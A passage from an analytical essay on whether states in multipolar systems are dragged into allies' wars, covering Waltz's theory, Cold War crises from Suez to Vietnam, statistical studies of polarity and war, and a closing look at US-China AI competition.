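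Dependence on allies was only one of the ways the war spread. In *Contagion and War* (2018), Vasquez treats alliances as one channel alongside others, such as shared borders and existing rivalries. The later entrants support his view. Japan's alliance with Britain did not require it to join, but its foreign minister, Katō Takaaki, saw a chance to gain territory. The Ottoman Empire joined Germany in return for gold, warships and the prospect of expansion. By the end, 29 nations had taken part, many of them seeking gains rather than rescuing an ally they depended on.

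### Recent comparisons with 1914

Writers still use 1914 as a warning. In *The Coming Storm* (2026), the historian Odd Arne Westad compares today's great-power rivalry, especially in East Asia, with the years before the First World War. He argues that Austria-Hungary's actions forced Germany into what might have been a passing Balkan crisis, which is close to Waltz's view. According to Fred Lawson's review, Westad hints that Russia now plays the part of Austria-Hungary, with China as its stronger partner.

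Lawson doubts the comparison on this point. Russia may have a fragile political system and a weak economy outside oil and gas, but its army is strong enough that China feels no pressure to rescue it, and the war in Ukraine has not drawn China in. Under the joining rule, China has little to gain by fighting for an ally that is not about to fall. Lawson also complains that Westad says very little about nuclear weapons, though he concedes that policymakers often treat these weapons as merely larger bombs.

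Earlier comparisons cast China as Germany and the United States as Britain. A book discussed by the Lowy Institute called this "neither precise nor helpful" for the China of 2014, and its editors thought relations between the United States and China looked easier to manage than the multipolar system of 1914. The Lowy commentary also says that English-speaking writers tend to overemphasise the rivalry between Britain and Germany. The war began with Austria-Hungary and Serbia, and Britain was the last of Europe's great powers to enter it that summer.

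## How free the superpowers were of their allies in the Cold War

If near-equality among allies helped spread the war of 1914, the Cold War should look different, because both superpowers had only much weaker allies. Waltz expected that the United States and the Soviet Union could overrule or even lose an ally without much danger to themselves. Several episodes fit this well, but the United States also fought long wars in Korea and Vietnam for small partners whose armies and industries it did not need.

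### Suez, France and China

In July 1956 Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal. Britain and France secretly arranged for Israel to attack Egypt, so that they could land troops on the pretext of separating the two sides. They did not tell the United States. President Eisenhower demanded a ceasefire, and when investors began selling the pound, his government blocked the loans Britain needed to support it. Britain stopped fighting the day after its first troops landed, and its forces left before the end of the year.

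As Waltz noted, the United States needed Britain and France far less than they needed it, so it could discipline both and still concentrate on its main adversary. The Suez crisis is good evidence that a superpower could overrule even its strongest allies, but weaker evidence that it could let a rival destroy them, as Germany feared would happen to Austria-Hungary in 1914. When the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, hinted at rocket attacks on Britain and France during the crisis, NATO's American commander publicly warned that an attack would bring retaliation.

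In 1966 President Charles de Gaulle withdrew French forces from NATO's integrated command and told the alliance to move its troops and headquarters out of France. Waltz thought the balance between the superpowers could easily absorb a defection of this kind. It did, but this was a mild test, because France stayed in the alliance and American troops in West Germany still stood between France and the Soviet army.

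China was a bigger test because each superpower "lost" it in turn. The United States lost it when the Communists won the civil war in 1949, and the Soviet Union lost it when the Sino-Soviet alliance broke down around 1960. In *Theory of International Politics*, Waltz argued that neither loss did much to the balance between the superpowers, and each remained far stronger than China. But both losses added to the superpowers' military burdens. Chinese troops were fighting Americans in Korea about a year after the Communist victory, and the Soviet Union later had to keep a large part of its army on the Chinese border.

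China's break with the Soviet Union also fits poorly with Waltz's view that followers usually have little choice but to stay. The break came about a decade before China turned to the United States, and China had no nuclear weapons for the first few of those years.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is a better example of Soviet freedom from allies. Fidel Castro had urged the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to launch a nuclear strike if the Americans invaded Cuba. Khrushchev instead agreed to remove his missiles without consulting Castro. President Kennedy promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. He could do this without his allies' consent, but he kept the promise secret, partly because he feared that NATO's members would think he had traded away their security.

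### Korea

That worry could make a small ally seem worth a war. Under the joining rule, a state stays out of a war for an ally worth 5 if fighting would mean losses of 30. But suppose its leaders think that abandoning this ally would also make other allies lose confidence and rivals grow bolder, leading to further losses worth 80 beyond the value of the ally itself. The loss at stake is then 85, so the state has reason to fight if it can raise the ally's chance of survival by half.

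In early 1950 the United States did not seem to value South Korea or Taiwan highly. Secretary of State Dean Acheson described an American defensive perimeter in Asia that left both out. President Truman had decided to stop supporting Taiwan even though he thought a Communist invasion was imminent (Berglund 2013). On 25 June North Korea invaded the South with Soviet artillery and heavy arms. Within a week Truman had committed ground troops to Korea and sent the Seventh Fleet to patrol the Taiwan Strait.

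Neither place had become more useful to the United States that week. Ellis (2026), in *The United States and the Causes of War*, attributes the American response to a suspicion that the Soviet-led bloc was testing American resolve and might invade other countries next. The United States therefore depended on its reputation. Truman's government quickly chose to fight, and it is hard to say that South Korea dragged it in, since South Korea had no defence treaty with the United States and had not launched the invasion.

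On the other side, Kim Il-sung had pressed Stalin for permission to invade. Stalin agreed in early 1950, but he made Kim get Mao's approval and told him not to expect Soviet troops. When American forces advanced towards the Chinese border that autumn, China sent an army to rescue North Korea, while Stalin provided weapons and, secretly, pilots. The Soviet Union limited its risk much as Waltz would expect, while China, its weaker ally, did most of the fighting and lost well over 100,000 soldiers.

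### The Taiwan Strait

Chiang Kai-shek, the leader of Taiwan, came closer to pulling a superpower into war. His forces held Quemoy and Matsu, small islands just off the Chinese coast, which China shelled in 1954–55 and again in 1958. His defence treaty with the United States, signed in December 1954, covered Taiwan but did not clearly cover these islands. Chiang nevertheless put about a third of his army on them, so that losing them would have crippled the defence of Taiwan.

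*How to entrap your protector*, a study of how the Ottoman Empire drew Britain into the crisis before the Crimean War, describes a similar tactic, in which a small state deliberately puts itself in danger of defeat. The study argues that this is likely to work if the small state's loyalty gives its protector an advantage over other powerful states, and if the arrangement is informal, with no clear point at which the protector's commitment ends. Both conditions held for the islands. The second raises a problem for Glenn Snyder's view that a vague commitment gives a state more control over its ally. The Americans had been vague about the islands to restrain Chiang, but this also left their own commitment without a clear limit.

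According to The Strategist, American military leaders concluded in 1958 that conventional forces alone could not defeat China. Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, at first resisted calls for atomic strikes but agreed that they would probably use nuclear weapons if Mao did not back down. Dulles doubted that the islands had much strategic value but feared that losing them would encourage Communist aggression elsewhere. Defense One's *A lesson from 1958 could help deter China from taking Taiwan* (2025) describes the United States, the Soviet Union, China and Taiwan as on the brink of nuclear war.

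The risk may also have had domestic causes. *Risk, Decision Making, and Intertemporal Choice*, which draws on declassified records of both crises, argues that political pressures can give presidents short time horizons and make them more willing than their military advisers to take risks.

The Soviet Union also had a difficult ally in 1958. Khrushchev visited Beijing three weeks before the shelling began, but Mao apparently did not tell him it was planned. Khrushchev publicly promised to defend China only after the worst danger had passed, and the next year he stopped helping China build an atomic bomb. The United States also tried to restrain its ally, and in October Dulles got Chiang to declare that he would not rely mainly on force to return to the mainland. Both superpowers regained some control over their allies, but only after a quarrel over small islands had brought them close to a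 war neither wanted.

### Vietnam

American leaders were less reluctant in Vietnam. South Vietnam's governments were weak and often ignored American advice, but they did not trick the United States into sending half a million troops. The United States was not a helpless follower, since its officials encouraged the generals who overthrew President Ngo Dinh Diem in 1963.

The reasons American officials gave one another for fighting in Vietnam had more to do with reputation than with South Vietnam itself. In March 1965 John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defence, gave a weight of 70% to avoiding a humiliating defeat that would damage the American reputation as a guarantor, 20% to keeping South Vietnamese territory out of Chinese hands, and 10% to a better life for the South Vietnamese. A month earlier McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, had recommended bombing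 North Vietnam. He put the chance of success between 25% and 75%, but thought the bombing would be worthwhile even if it failed, because nobody could then say the United States had not tried.

Bundy's reasoning does not fit the joining rule, under which a state has no reason to fight if its help won't change the result. If a state's reputation depends on trying, it may fight even when it expects to lose. Concern for reputation can therefore lead a state into wars that military dependence would not.

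It also rested on a doubtful belief about what allies want. Glenn Snyder had argued in 1961 that allies feel safer when their protector fights for places of trivial importance, because they infer that it would surely fight for them too. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Article Review 112* discusses work by Ronald Krebs and Jennifer Spindel that challenges this claim. Allied behaviour over Vietnam also gives some reason to doubt it. Britain refused to send troops, and de Gaulle publicly urged the Americans to leave. South Korea and Australia, which were closer to the war, did send troops. If distant allies saw the war as a waste of forces that might otherwise have protected them, fighting it would not have reassured them.

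The United States eventually let South Vietnam fall. It signed a peace agreement in January 1973 after threatening to sign without its ally, and it did not return when the North conquered the South in 1975. Its position against the Soviet Union survived. Waltz had written that neither success nor failure in Vietnam mattered much to the international balance, and he was probably right. But American leaders acted for years as if he were wrong, and the war killed about 58,000 Americans and many times that number of Vietnamese.

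### When the other side is divided

Christensen (2011) gave a different reason why these wars were so hard to avoid or end. He argued in *Worse than a Monolith* that a divided enemy alliance can be more dangerous than a united one, because its members send confusing signals when they coordinate badly and don't want to look less committed than their rivals for leadership.

In 1954 the Soviet Union and China worked together to press the Vietnamese Communists to accept a settlement that left them only the northern half of Vietnam. By the mid-1960s the two were rivals. China accused the Soviet Union of betraying revolution and opposed peace talks, so the Soviets could not push North Vietnam towards a compromise without seeming to prove the Chinese right. Both sent aid, and North Vietnam could accept it without obeying either of them.

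Korea was another example. Christensen argued that Stalin, Mao and Kim coordinated poorly before the invasion of South Korea, and that China did not have strong forces in place early enough to deter the Americans from entering North Korea. The United States had also been unclear, because it was still working out how to defend its friends in Asia.

North Vietnam had room to bargain in a bipolar world. This is a difficulty for Waltz's theory, because he expected small states to have more room when there were several great powers to choose from. North Vietnam could bargain because China, though not a great power by Waltz's count, was strong enough to be a second patron.

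### Overreaction and miscalculation

Waltz thought that overreaction was inherent in a world of two superpowers, because neither could hope that an ally would stop the other. Each therefore responded to nearly everything the other did. Communist guerrillas in Greece led to the Truman Doctrine, an American promise to help governments resist Communism, and the plan for a West German government led to the Soviet blockade of Berlin.

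Waltz even found frequent crises reassuring. A crisis occurs when one state resists a change that another wants, so if interests conflict and there are no crises, a state may be making gains unopposed. In a multipolar world, by contrast, an ambitious state can hope that its opponents will not unite in time, as Waltz thought Bethmann Hollweg and Hitler had. He considered miscalculation worse than overreaction because it allows a danger to grow until it brings the great powers to war. He also thought overreaction partly corrected itself, because when only two states matter, both can see the consequences of a reckless move. He noted that the two superpowers, though famous for impulsiveness, had been cautious in every crucial case.

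But overreaction is the lesser evil only if it leads to nothing worse than wasted money and limited wars. In 1958 American leaders were prepared to use nuclear weapons over islands that Dulles did not much value. Waltz could answer that the crisis ended safely, as the more dangerous one over Cuba did in 1962, but two or three narrow escapes are weak evidence that such crises usually end safely.

Christensen and Snyder also noticed that Waltz seems to predict two opposite policies for a superpower. It should be able to ignore its small allies because their loss hardly matters, yet it should also rush to defend them because nobody else will. They tried to resolve this tension by putting the stakes first. If nothing important is at stake, it does not matter that nobody else will act, so a superpower should intervene only in proportion to the power it stands to lose. They called this "limited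 liability" and blamed departures from it on faulty perceptions and domestic politics. In their view, bipolarity reduces overreaction but does not prevent it.

This explanation fits Vietnam reasonably well. Little power was at stake there, and Johnson remembered how Truman's opponents had attacked him for losing China. It fits Korea less well, because Waltz gave a structural reason for Truman's reaction: when there are only two great powers, each easily takes the other's gain as its own loss. If that belief results from having only two great powers, it can't also be a domestic accident that the theory leaves out. Christensen and Snyder also wrote that the assets at risk in such interventions are marginal by definition. That may be true of South Vietnam, but not of Japan or West Germany, and American leaders said they were fighting in Asia partly to keep the confidence of allies like these.

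### Counting American entanglements

Beckley (2015), in *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, examined every American military conflict since 1948, rather than a few famous cases, to see how far formal alliance commitments had driven American involvement. He found five possible cases of entanglement in 65 years, during which the United States had more than 60 formal allies. Even these were doubtful, because in each case the United States had other important motives or limited its support, or the alliance helped keep the conflict from growing.

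Beckley also found four cases in which allies kept the United States from escalating and seven in which the United States broke a commitment, restrained an ally from attacking someone, or did both. The true number of such cases is probably higher because, as he acknowledged, he studied only conflicts and so could not count wars that an ally's good advice prevented. In many conflicts, American leaders wanted to fight and had to coax their allies into joining. He blamed American overreach mainly on leaders who defined their country's interests too broadly.

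The RAND review by Priebe and colleagues could find only what earlier scholars had looked for, but it used a wider test. It counted cases in which the United States acted to protect its reputation for keeping commitments, or came to treat an ally's interests as its own. The two lists overlap only in part:

| Conflict | Beckley | Priebe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Korea, from 1950 | No | Yes |
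| Taiwan Strait | Crises of 1954 and 1995–96 | Two conflicts short of war |
| Vietnam | Yes | Yes |
| Bosnia and Kosovo, 1990s | Yes | No |
| Libya, 2011 | No | Yes |

The difference over Korea probably comes from the tests. The United States had no formal alliance with South Korea in 1950, so no alliance commitment could have driven it to fight, but it did fear for its reputation.

Only two of Beckley's five cases, the 1954 crisis and Vietnam, are evidence about bipolarity. The other three came after 1991, when the United States had no equal and should have been freer of its allies than ever. That is two possible cases in about 43 years of bipolarity and three in the following 22. These are too few to show a trend, but they are some evidence that a state can become entangled without depending on anyone. War against a weak opponent like Serbia also required little of the United States, so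 even a minor interest in pleasing allies could be enough to bring it in.

The American Conservative's *Entangling and Enabling Alliances* objected that Beckley's test was too narrow. NATO members did not need defending from Libya or Yugoslavia, but some of them wanted the United States to attack. The article argues that the United States would not have done so without them. On this view, leaders who define American interests broadly do so partly by adopting their allies' interests, so Beckley's explanation overlaps with the one he rejects. The article also quotes the political scientist Dan Drezner's remark that Vietnam is a rather large exception to a finding that entanglement is rare. A count of conflicts gives a long war such as Vietnam the same weight as a brief standoff.

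In *Who is an ally, and why does it matter?*, Armbruster and Friedman (2022) extended the criticism to "quasi-allies", countries that the United States supports but has no treaty obligation to defend. They argued that these countries also entangle the United States and take more risks because of its help. South Korea in 1950 would be an early example of entanglement, though hardly of risk-taking encouraged by American help.

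Brands and Feaver (2017), in *What Are America's Alliances Good For?*, reversed the argument, holding that alliances come from entanglements that already exist. They argued that the United States fought in both world wars and the Gulf War for countries it had not been allied with, because it could not let a hostile power dominate an important region. They also wrote that scholars had found few if any clear cases in which alliance commitments alone dragged the United States into a shooting war. Since hardly any war has a single cause, the word "alone" makes this claim easy to accept.

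The United States stayed free of its allies partly by taking precautions. Brands and Feaver point out that it put loopholes into its agreements with Chiang and with Syngman Rhee of South Korea, both of whom wanted to reconquer lost territory. These loopholes still support Waltz, because a loophole helps only a state that would be secure even if its ally lost. Germany also had a loophole in 1914 and did not use it.

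### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons could also explain the superpowers' freedom from their allies. Waltz doubted that bipolarity alone had kept the peace between the superpowers, and he thought one of their crises would probably have led to war in earlier times. He named nuclear weapons as the other main force for peace. He argued that a state with a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, gains nothing from comparing the size of its nuclear forces with its rival's.

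Waltz's reasoning about deterrence between rivals also applies to allies. A state that can destroy any attacker does not need an ally's divisions to survive, so losing the ally does it less harm, while joining the ally's war may destroy it. Both effects would hold with two great powers or with six. If nuclear weapons explain why the superpowers could let their allies lose, several great powers with secure arsenals should be able to do the same, but if the reason is that there were only two great powers, several should still be chained together.

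The Cold War cannot show whether bipolarity or nuclear weapons made the superpowers less dependent on their allies, because the two arrived together. However, the Soviet Union was briefly a superpower without the bomb. In June 1948, fourteen months before the first Soviet nuclear test, Stalin had Yugoslavia expelled from the Communist bloc. He thought he could do without an ally on the Adriatic despite the American nuclear monopoly. This favours Waltz's explanation, which is bipolarity, though Yugoslavia was a small ally and Stalin seems to have expected its leader, Tito, to fall quickly.

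Nuclear weapons also gave the United States new reasons to worry about its allies. Until it had long-range missiles, many of its bombers needed bases in other countries. It also promised to use nuclear weapons early in a war to defend Western Europe, as Brands and Feaver note. Europeans could reasonably doubt that an American president would risk New York to save Paris. Because the promise was so hard to believe, the United States had more need of a reputation for keeping its promises, which may be one reason American leaders took Korea and Vietnam so seriously.

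France tested its first nuclear weapon in 1960, six years before it left NATO's military command. De Gaulle argued that a country with its own arsenal did not have to trust another with its survival. France became more independent while the number of great powers stayed at two. But China had already quarrelled openly with the Soviet Union before it tested its first bomb in 1964, so an ally did not need nuclear weapons to break with a superpower.

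## What the data say about the number of great powers and the spread of war

Waltz's most direct opponents, Deutsch and Singer (1964), argued in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* that wars should become less frequent and less intense as the number of great powers rises above two. They reasoned that when there are more powers, a state's opponent on one issue is more likely to be its partner on another, so fewer pairs of states become enemies on everything. Each state also has less attention for any one rival. They suggested that a state must give a rival some minimum share of its attention before it behaves in ways that lead to war, and that adding more powers can push the share below this minimum.

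They also used "stability" to mean something closer to peace than Waltz did. They called a system stable if no state was likely to become dominant, most states would probably survive and a large war was unlikely.

### More pairs, less attention

Among n great powers there are n(n−1)/2 pairs. If each power divides its attention evenly, each rival gets 1/(n−1) of it.

| Great powers | Pairs | Attention to each rival | Great powers that could join a war between two others |
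|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 25% | 3 |

As the number of great powers rises, each can give a smaller share of its attention to any one rival, which supports Deutsch and Singer's argument. If a quarrel becomes dangerous only when a state gives it at least 30% of its attention, a quarrel between any two powers can become dangerous in a system of two or three powers, but not in a system of five.

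But each pair is also a possible war, and there are ten times as many pairs among five powers as between two. Suppose that two powers with no other rivals have a 2% chance of going to war in any year. The total risk in a larger system then depends on how quickly the danger falls as attention is divided (these figures are invented, and treat each pair's risk as independent):

| Yearly chance of at least one war | 2 powers | 3 powers | 5 powers |
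|---|---|---|---|
| Attention makes no difference | 2% | 6% | 18% |
| Danger falls in proportion to attention | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| Danger falls with the square of attention | 2% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

Deutsch and Singer's claim therefore holds only if halving the attention one state gives another more than halves the danger of war between them. That is plausible for arms races, where each side reacts to the other. It is less plausible if states don't divide their attention evenly. France before 1914 worried mostly about Germany, however many other great powers there were.

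The same arithmetic can support Waltz's view on the spread of war, as the last column of the first table shows. If each bystander has a 20% chance of joining, a war between two of three powers has a 20% chance of spreading, and a war between two of five has a 49% chance. A war between the only two great powers can't spread to a third, but it already involves every great power. The partnerships that Deutsch and Singer saw as a restraint may also give bystanders a reason to join.

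In Deutsch and Singer's model, even multipolar systems eventually destroyed themselves, though tight bipolar systems were more unstable in both the short and the long run. Deutsch and Singer hoped that a move towards multipolarity in the 1960s, with the spread of nuclear weapons slowed or controlled, would give the world time to find a better basis for order.

### How often wars start and how large they become

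Because theory can support either conclusion, scholars have turned to the historical record. In *The Power of Power Politics*, Vasquez summarised several of the main tests, including those by Jack Levy (1985), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita (1978) and Edward Mansfield (1992). Wayman (*Bipolarity and War*), Thompson (*Polarity, the Long Cycle, and Global Power Warfare*, 1986) and Hopf (1991) conducted other tests.

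| Study | Period | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy (1985) | Five centuries | Periods that historians regard as unipolar, bipolar or multipolar | Bipolar periods had more wars than multipolar ones, but smaller wars |
| Wayman | 1815–1965 | Years in which the top two great powers held more or less than half of all great-power capabilities | Wars were smaller when the top two held more than half |
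| Thompson | 1494–1983 | Warfare between global powers under each type of polarity | Much more warfare under multipolarity overall, but not in every period |
| Hopf | 1495–1559 | Europe before and after a change in polarity | The level of instability stayed the same |
| Mansfield (1992) | 19th and 20th centuries | How concentrated power was | Most wars began when concentration was moderate |
| Bueno de Mesquita (1978) | 1816–1965 | Whether alliance blocs were tightening | Nearly 80% of wars with three or more states came as blocs tightened, and none as they loosened |

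Levy and Wayman found a similar pattern. Multipolar years made up 34% of Wayman's period and had 27% of the wars involving great powers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But three-quarters of the wars in multipolar years were large, including both world wars, while about three-quarters of those in bipolar years were small. Counting wars alone would not show this difference in size. The pattern is roughly what we would expect if chain-ganging spreads wars without starting more of them.

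However, Wayman measured the size of a war in nation-months, the total number of months that all the participating states spent fighting. A war in which six states fight for ten months scores 60, and so does a war in which two states fight for thirty months. A long war between two states can therefore count as large even if no other state joins it.

Wayman also defines bipolarity much more loosely than Waltz does. If five great powers have 28, 24, 18, 16 and 14 units of strength, the top two hold 52% of the total, so Wayman would class the system as bipolar even though Waltz would count five great powers. That is why about two-thirds of the years from 1815 to 1965 could qualify as bipolar, although Waltz found no bipolar system before 1945. Wayman's result is good evidence that wars are smaller when power is more concentrated, and it fits the view that inequality of power matters at least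 as much as the number of great powers.

The other studies disagree partly because they classify the same years differently. Thompson found the least warfare in unipolar and nearly unipolar years, while Levy found the biggest wars in unipolar periods. Levy's unipolar periods included years in which a dominant state fought a coalition of the others and lost. Michael Wallace objected to Levy's treating 1797–1815 as unipolar, because Britain contested French dominance throughout.

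Mansfield's result depends on what counts as one war. He listed eleven wars for 1845–69, when concentration was moderate, and at least eight were connected with the unification of Italy or Germany. Vasquez pointed out that much of the pattern would disappear if scholars counted these as two wars, just as they count the Napoleonic Wars as one.

Hopf's study is valuable because it examines a change in polarity that happened long before nuclear weapons. He found that instability stayed the same despite this change, and attributed this to the offence-defence balance, including strategic beliefs and how easily a conqueror could add to its power. Christensen and Snyder also stressed beliefs about attack and defence, but expected them to cause trouble mainly in multipolar systems.

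### Great powers and blocs

Bueno de Mesquita's result concerns blocs rather than the number of great powers. Wayman measured both and found them almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01 between power polarization and alliance polarization over the whole period. Before periods of heavy warfare, alliances tended to consolidate into blocs in the twentieth century but to break up in the nineteenth.

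Even measures of blocs can conflict. By Wayman's measure, the 1950s had the tightest blocs since the Napoleonic Wars. By an earlier measure from Bueno de Mesquita, the same decade was one of the four most multipolar, because that measure covered all states and gave every cluster equal weight. For 1960, it counted Finland and Mongolia as a separate cluster. Adding this cluster to the ten others raised the number of possible pairs of clusters from 45 to 55, as much as adding NATO would have.

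To combine the findings, Vasquez suggested that a world war may require several great powers, alliances that divide them into two hostile blocs, and a rough balance between the blocs. This is close to Waltz's view that a reckless ally has the most influence when the blocs are evenly matched. But there have been few world wars, and Vasquez already knew what had preceded each one when he drew up these conditions.

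Kegley and Raymond (1992), in *Must We Fear a Post-Cold War Multipolar System?*, reviewed the existing studies and concluded that it would be premature to regard multipolar systems as inherently unstable. They later compared six multipolar periods between 1495 and 1939 and advised states to avoid polarizing alliances and build binding norms. Peter Wallensteen's study of 1816–1976 gives some support to the advice about norms. He found no wars between major powers in periods when they had agreed on rules for their relations, and half as many militarized crises as in other periods. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the rules, since governments that don't want to fight are more likely to agree on rules.

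In its 2023 review, the Stimson Center accepted that multipolar periods have more wars but thought these were more likely to be civil wars and small conflicts than wars between great powers. That is nearly the reverse of what Levy and Wayman found. The center cited the previous thirty years, in which wars between states became rarer and civil wars more common. But many scholars regard those years as unipolar, so they are poor evidence about multipolarity.

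### Who joins a war that others have started

Studies of whether outside states join a war once it has begun come closer to measuring chain-ganging. Siverson and Starr (1990) studied wars up to 1965 and compared states that had a warring neighbour or ally with states that had neither. Having a warring neighbour or ally made a state more likely to join, especially if it had both. This is consistent with states joining because they fear losing an ally next door, but states might also join nearby wars to take territory.

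Vasquez and Rundlett (2016), in *Alliances as a Necessary Condition of Multiparty Wars*, argued that wars almost never grow beyond two states without prior alliances. According to Peace Science Digest's *Are Alliances a Prerequisite for Multiparty War?*, they studied 35 wars with three or more participants and 55 with two, all between 1816 and 2007. Alliances preceded 91% of the larger wars and 58% of the two-party wars. Rivalries preceded about two-thirds of the larger wars, and participants shared borders in about 60% of them, so neither rivalry nor shared borders came as close to being necessary.

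These percentages imply that about 32 wars of each kind had prior alliances:

| | Two participants | Three or more | Share with three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior alliances | 32 | 32 | 50% |
| No prior alliances | 23 | 3 | 12% |

Even with alliances, about half the wars stayed between two states. Some of the gap between 50% and 12% may also come from the number of participants. If every state had a 35% chance of having an ally, and alliances had no effect on joining, at least one participant would still have an ally in about 58% of two-state wars and 88% of five-state wars. How much this matters depends on which alliances the study counted.

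In *Which Wars Spread?*, Shirkey looked for the causes of a war's spread in the original war itself. He argued that outsiders are more likely to join wars that begin with a commitment problem, in which a rising state can't convince its rival that it won't exploit its future strength. Such wars tend to be long and to have ambitious aims, so they threaten the regional balance of power and offer more spoils.

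He used shifts in relative strength over the five years ending the year before the war as a sign of a commitment problem. If A is the rising state and B the declining one, the shift is:

1 − (A's earlier strength × B's later strength) / (A's later strength × B's earlier strength)

For example, if A grows from 10 to 12 and B shrinks from 10 to 9, the shift is 1 − 90/120, or 0.25. Shirkey had data on the shift for 79 of the 94 wars between states from 1816 to 2008. These are his estimates for a great power in the same region as a war and bordering it by land:

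| | Average shift | Shift one standard deviation larger |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of joining before 1945 | 33% | 45% |
| Chance of joining after 1945 | 7% | 11% |

Shirkey explained that the chance of a given state joining a war was lower after 1945 mainly because there were many more states, most of which stay out of any given war. The lower chance therefore does not mean that wars stopped spreading.

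Defence pacts made states more likely to join a war within the first 30 days, but had no clear effect on joining later or overall. Only 27 of the 99 cases of joining in the data came that early. Shirkey thought pacts probably showed no clear effect later because the allies who were going to keep their promises had already joined, leaving mostly those who never would. That fits 1914, when Germany, France and Britain all entered within days. But only states that acted to protect the balance of power could be examples of chain-ganging, and his main count of joiners also includes states that wanted territory and states that entered because they were attacked, such as Greece in the First World War.

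Jackson and Nei (2014), in *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade*, reached a more hopeful conclusion about alliances. In their model, trade gives countries a reason to form more alliances, which makes them less vulnerable to attack. Trade also removes their incentive to attack their own allies. This need not contradict Vasquez and Rundlett, since alliances could prevent many wars and still spread the ones that start.

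The rate of wars between states has fallen more than tenfold since 1950. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that trade networks grew nearly fourfold over the same period. But Jackson and Nei acknowledged that nuclear weapons and bipolarity also arrived at that time, so the timing can't establish that trade caused the decline.

### The missing link

None of these studies tests Waltz's whole argument, that states in multipolar systems depend more on their allies and are therefore more likely to join their wars. Wayman compared the distribution of power with the size of wars. The studies of why states join wars looked at alliances, borders and shifts in power, but did not test whether states were more likely to join in multipolar systems. None of the studies measured how much worse off a state would have been if its ally had fallen.

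Wayman came closest in his theory, arguing, much as Waltz did, that a self-sufficient great power can leave an extreme ally isolated until it compromises. But he also defined a bipolar system as one in which the two leading powers have "autonomy in self-defense", and he classed ancient Greece as multipolar partly because Athens and Sparta both relied on their allies. Athens could not let Corinth take Corcyra's navy, and Sparta could not let its ally Corinth lose. Stanley Hoffmann cited the same conflict, the Peloponnesian War, in his dispute with Mearsheimer, who had defended bipolarity. Under Wayman's definition, chain-ganging can't happen in a bipolar system, because a system whose leading states need their allies counts as multipolar.

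A better test would measure dependence separately. For each great power with an ally at war, including those that stayed out, researchers would estimate the quantities in the joining rule, especially how much the ally's defeat would have harmed that power. They would then check whether dependence was greater when there were more great powers. Government records might make this possible for some crises, though leaders who want to fight have a reason to exaggerate how much they need an ally.

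Even with good measurements, there would be only one bipolar period to study, by Waltz's count. Its forty years of peace between the superpowers are not forty independent tests, because the two powers were the same every year and both had nuclear weapons in nearly all of them. Great-power wars were also becoming rarer for other reasons. Levy (2017), in *War and Peace*, reports an average of about one such war per decade over the past five centuries, but only three in the twentieth century and arguably none since 1945. If this decline began before 1945, the Cold War would probably have been more peaceful than earlier periods regardless of the number of great powers.

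Scholars can find more bipolar periods by using a looser definition, as Levy and Wayman did, but they are then testing a slightly different claim. Classifications also vary a good deal. According to the Stimson Center, one study described the system of 1919 as unipolar, another as balanced multipolarity and a third as unbalanced multipolarity.

States may also choose allies because they expect a war. Shirkey gives the example of Russia, which had decided to join Austria in a war against Prussia before the Seven Years War began in 1756. An alliance formed after such a decision would predict Russia's entry into the war without having caused it. Wayman suggested that the threat of war may instead have led nineteenth-century states to leave their blocs to keep their options open, which would explain why alliances broke up before wars in that century.

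### How many great powers there are now

Scholars still disagree about how to count great powers. The Stimson Center described three main positions in 2023. Øystein Tunsjø argues that the world is becoming bipolar because no third state is close to matching the United States or China. Barry Posen thinks a long multipolar period is plausible. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth call the world partially unipolar because no other country has America's global military reach. Motin counts three great powers, including Russia.

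The choice of measure explains some of this. One widely used index gives weight to population and steel production, and in the 1990s it put China ahead of the United States, which few observers believed. Michael Beckley instead multiplies a country's GDP by its GDP per person, to allow for the cost of supporting a large population. If two countries have the same GDP but one has four times as many people, his measure gives the more populous one a quarter of the other's strength. The United States looks far stronger than China on this measure.

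The Stimson Center prefers to combine several measures and concludes that power is spreading to countries such as India, Japan, Germany and Turkey. It cites Mark Leonard's estimate that the American and communist camps of 1950 produced 88% of world GDP, while the same countries now produce 57%. The estimate shows that a larger share of world output now comes from outside the old camps, but it does not show that India, Japan, Germany or Turkey has become a great power.

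These disagreements also affect what counts as a failed prediction. In 1990, Mearsheimer warned that a multipolar Europe would be more violent than Cold War Europe. Vasquez and the Stimson Center treat the decades that followed as evidence against him. But if those decades were unipolar, they did not test his claim about multipolarity.

People who see a new bipolar world often draw lessons from the Cold War. By Waltz's reasoning, the United States and China could each withstand losing an ally in such a world, and the main danger would be overreaction. Those who see continued American dominance emphasise that China has no comparable network of allies and that America's traditional partners are unlikely to change sides. If they are right, the United States has little reason to fight merely to keep an ally from defecting. It might still fight weaker states, and Nuno Monteiro argues that a unipolar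 system encourages such wars.

The Stimson Center thinks building a bloc against China could increase the risk of direct conflict, and it wants America's allies to take more responsibility for their own defence. This would make them less dependent on the United States, but on Waltz's argument it could also make the United States more dependent on them. If Japan became strong enough to provide much of the alliance's military power, the United States would need to protect it less but would lose more if Japan were defeated.

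## Whether states leading in AI would depend on partners

The number of leading powers in AI depends on whether we count states or companies. Two states lead, the United States and China, along with at least half a dozen companies. Waltz's argument is about states, because only states can promise to defend each other and go to war, but the companies own much of what an enemy would attack.

### Two states or several companies

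The United States leads in AI and China is close behind, though published measures disagree about how close. In April, *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the best American model was 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one. In June, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6%, after an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, a state newspaper, 2026) put it at about 3%.

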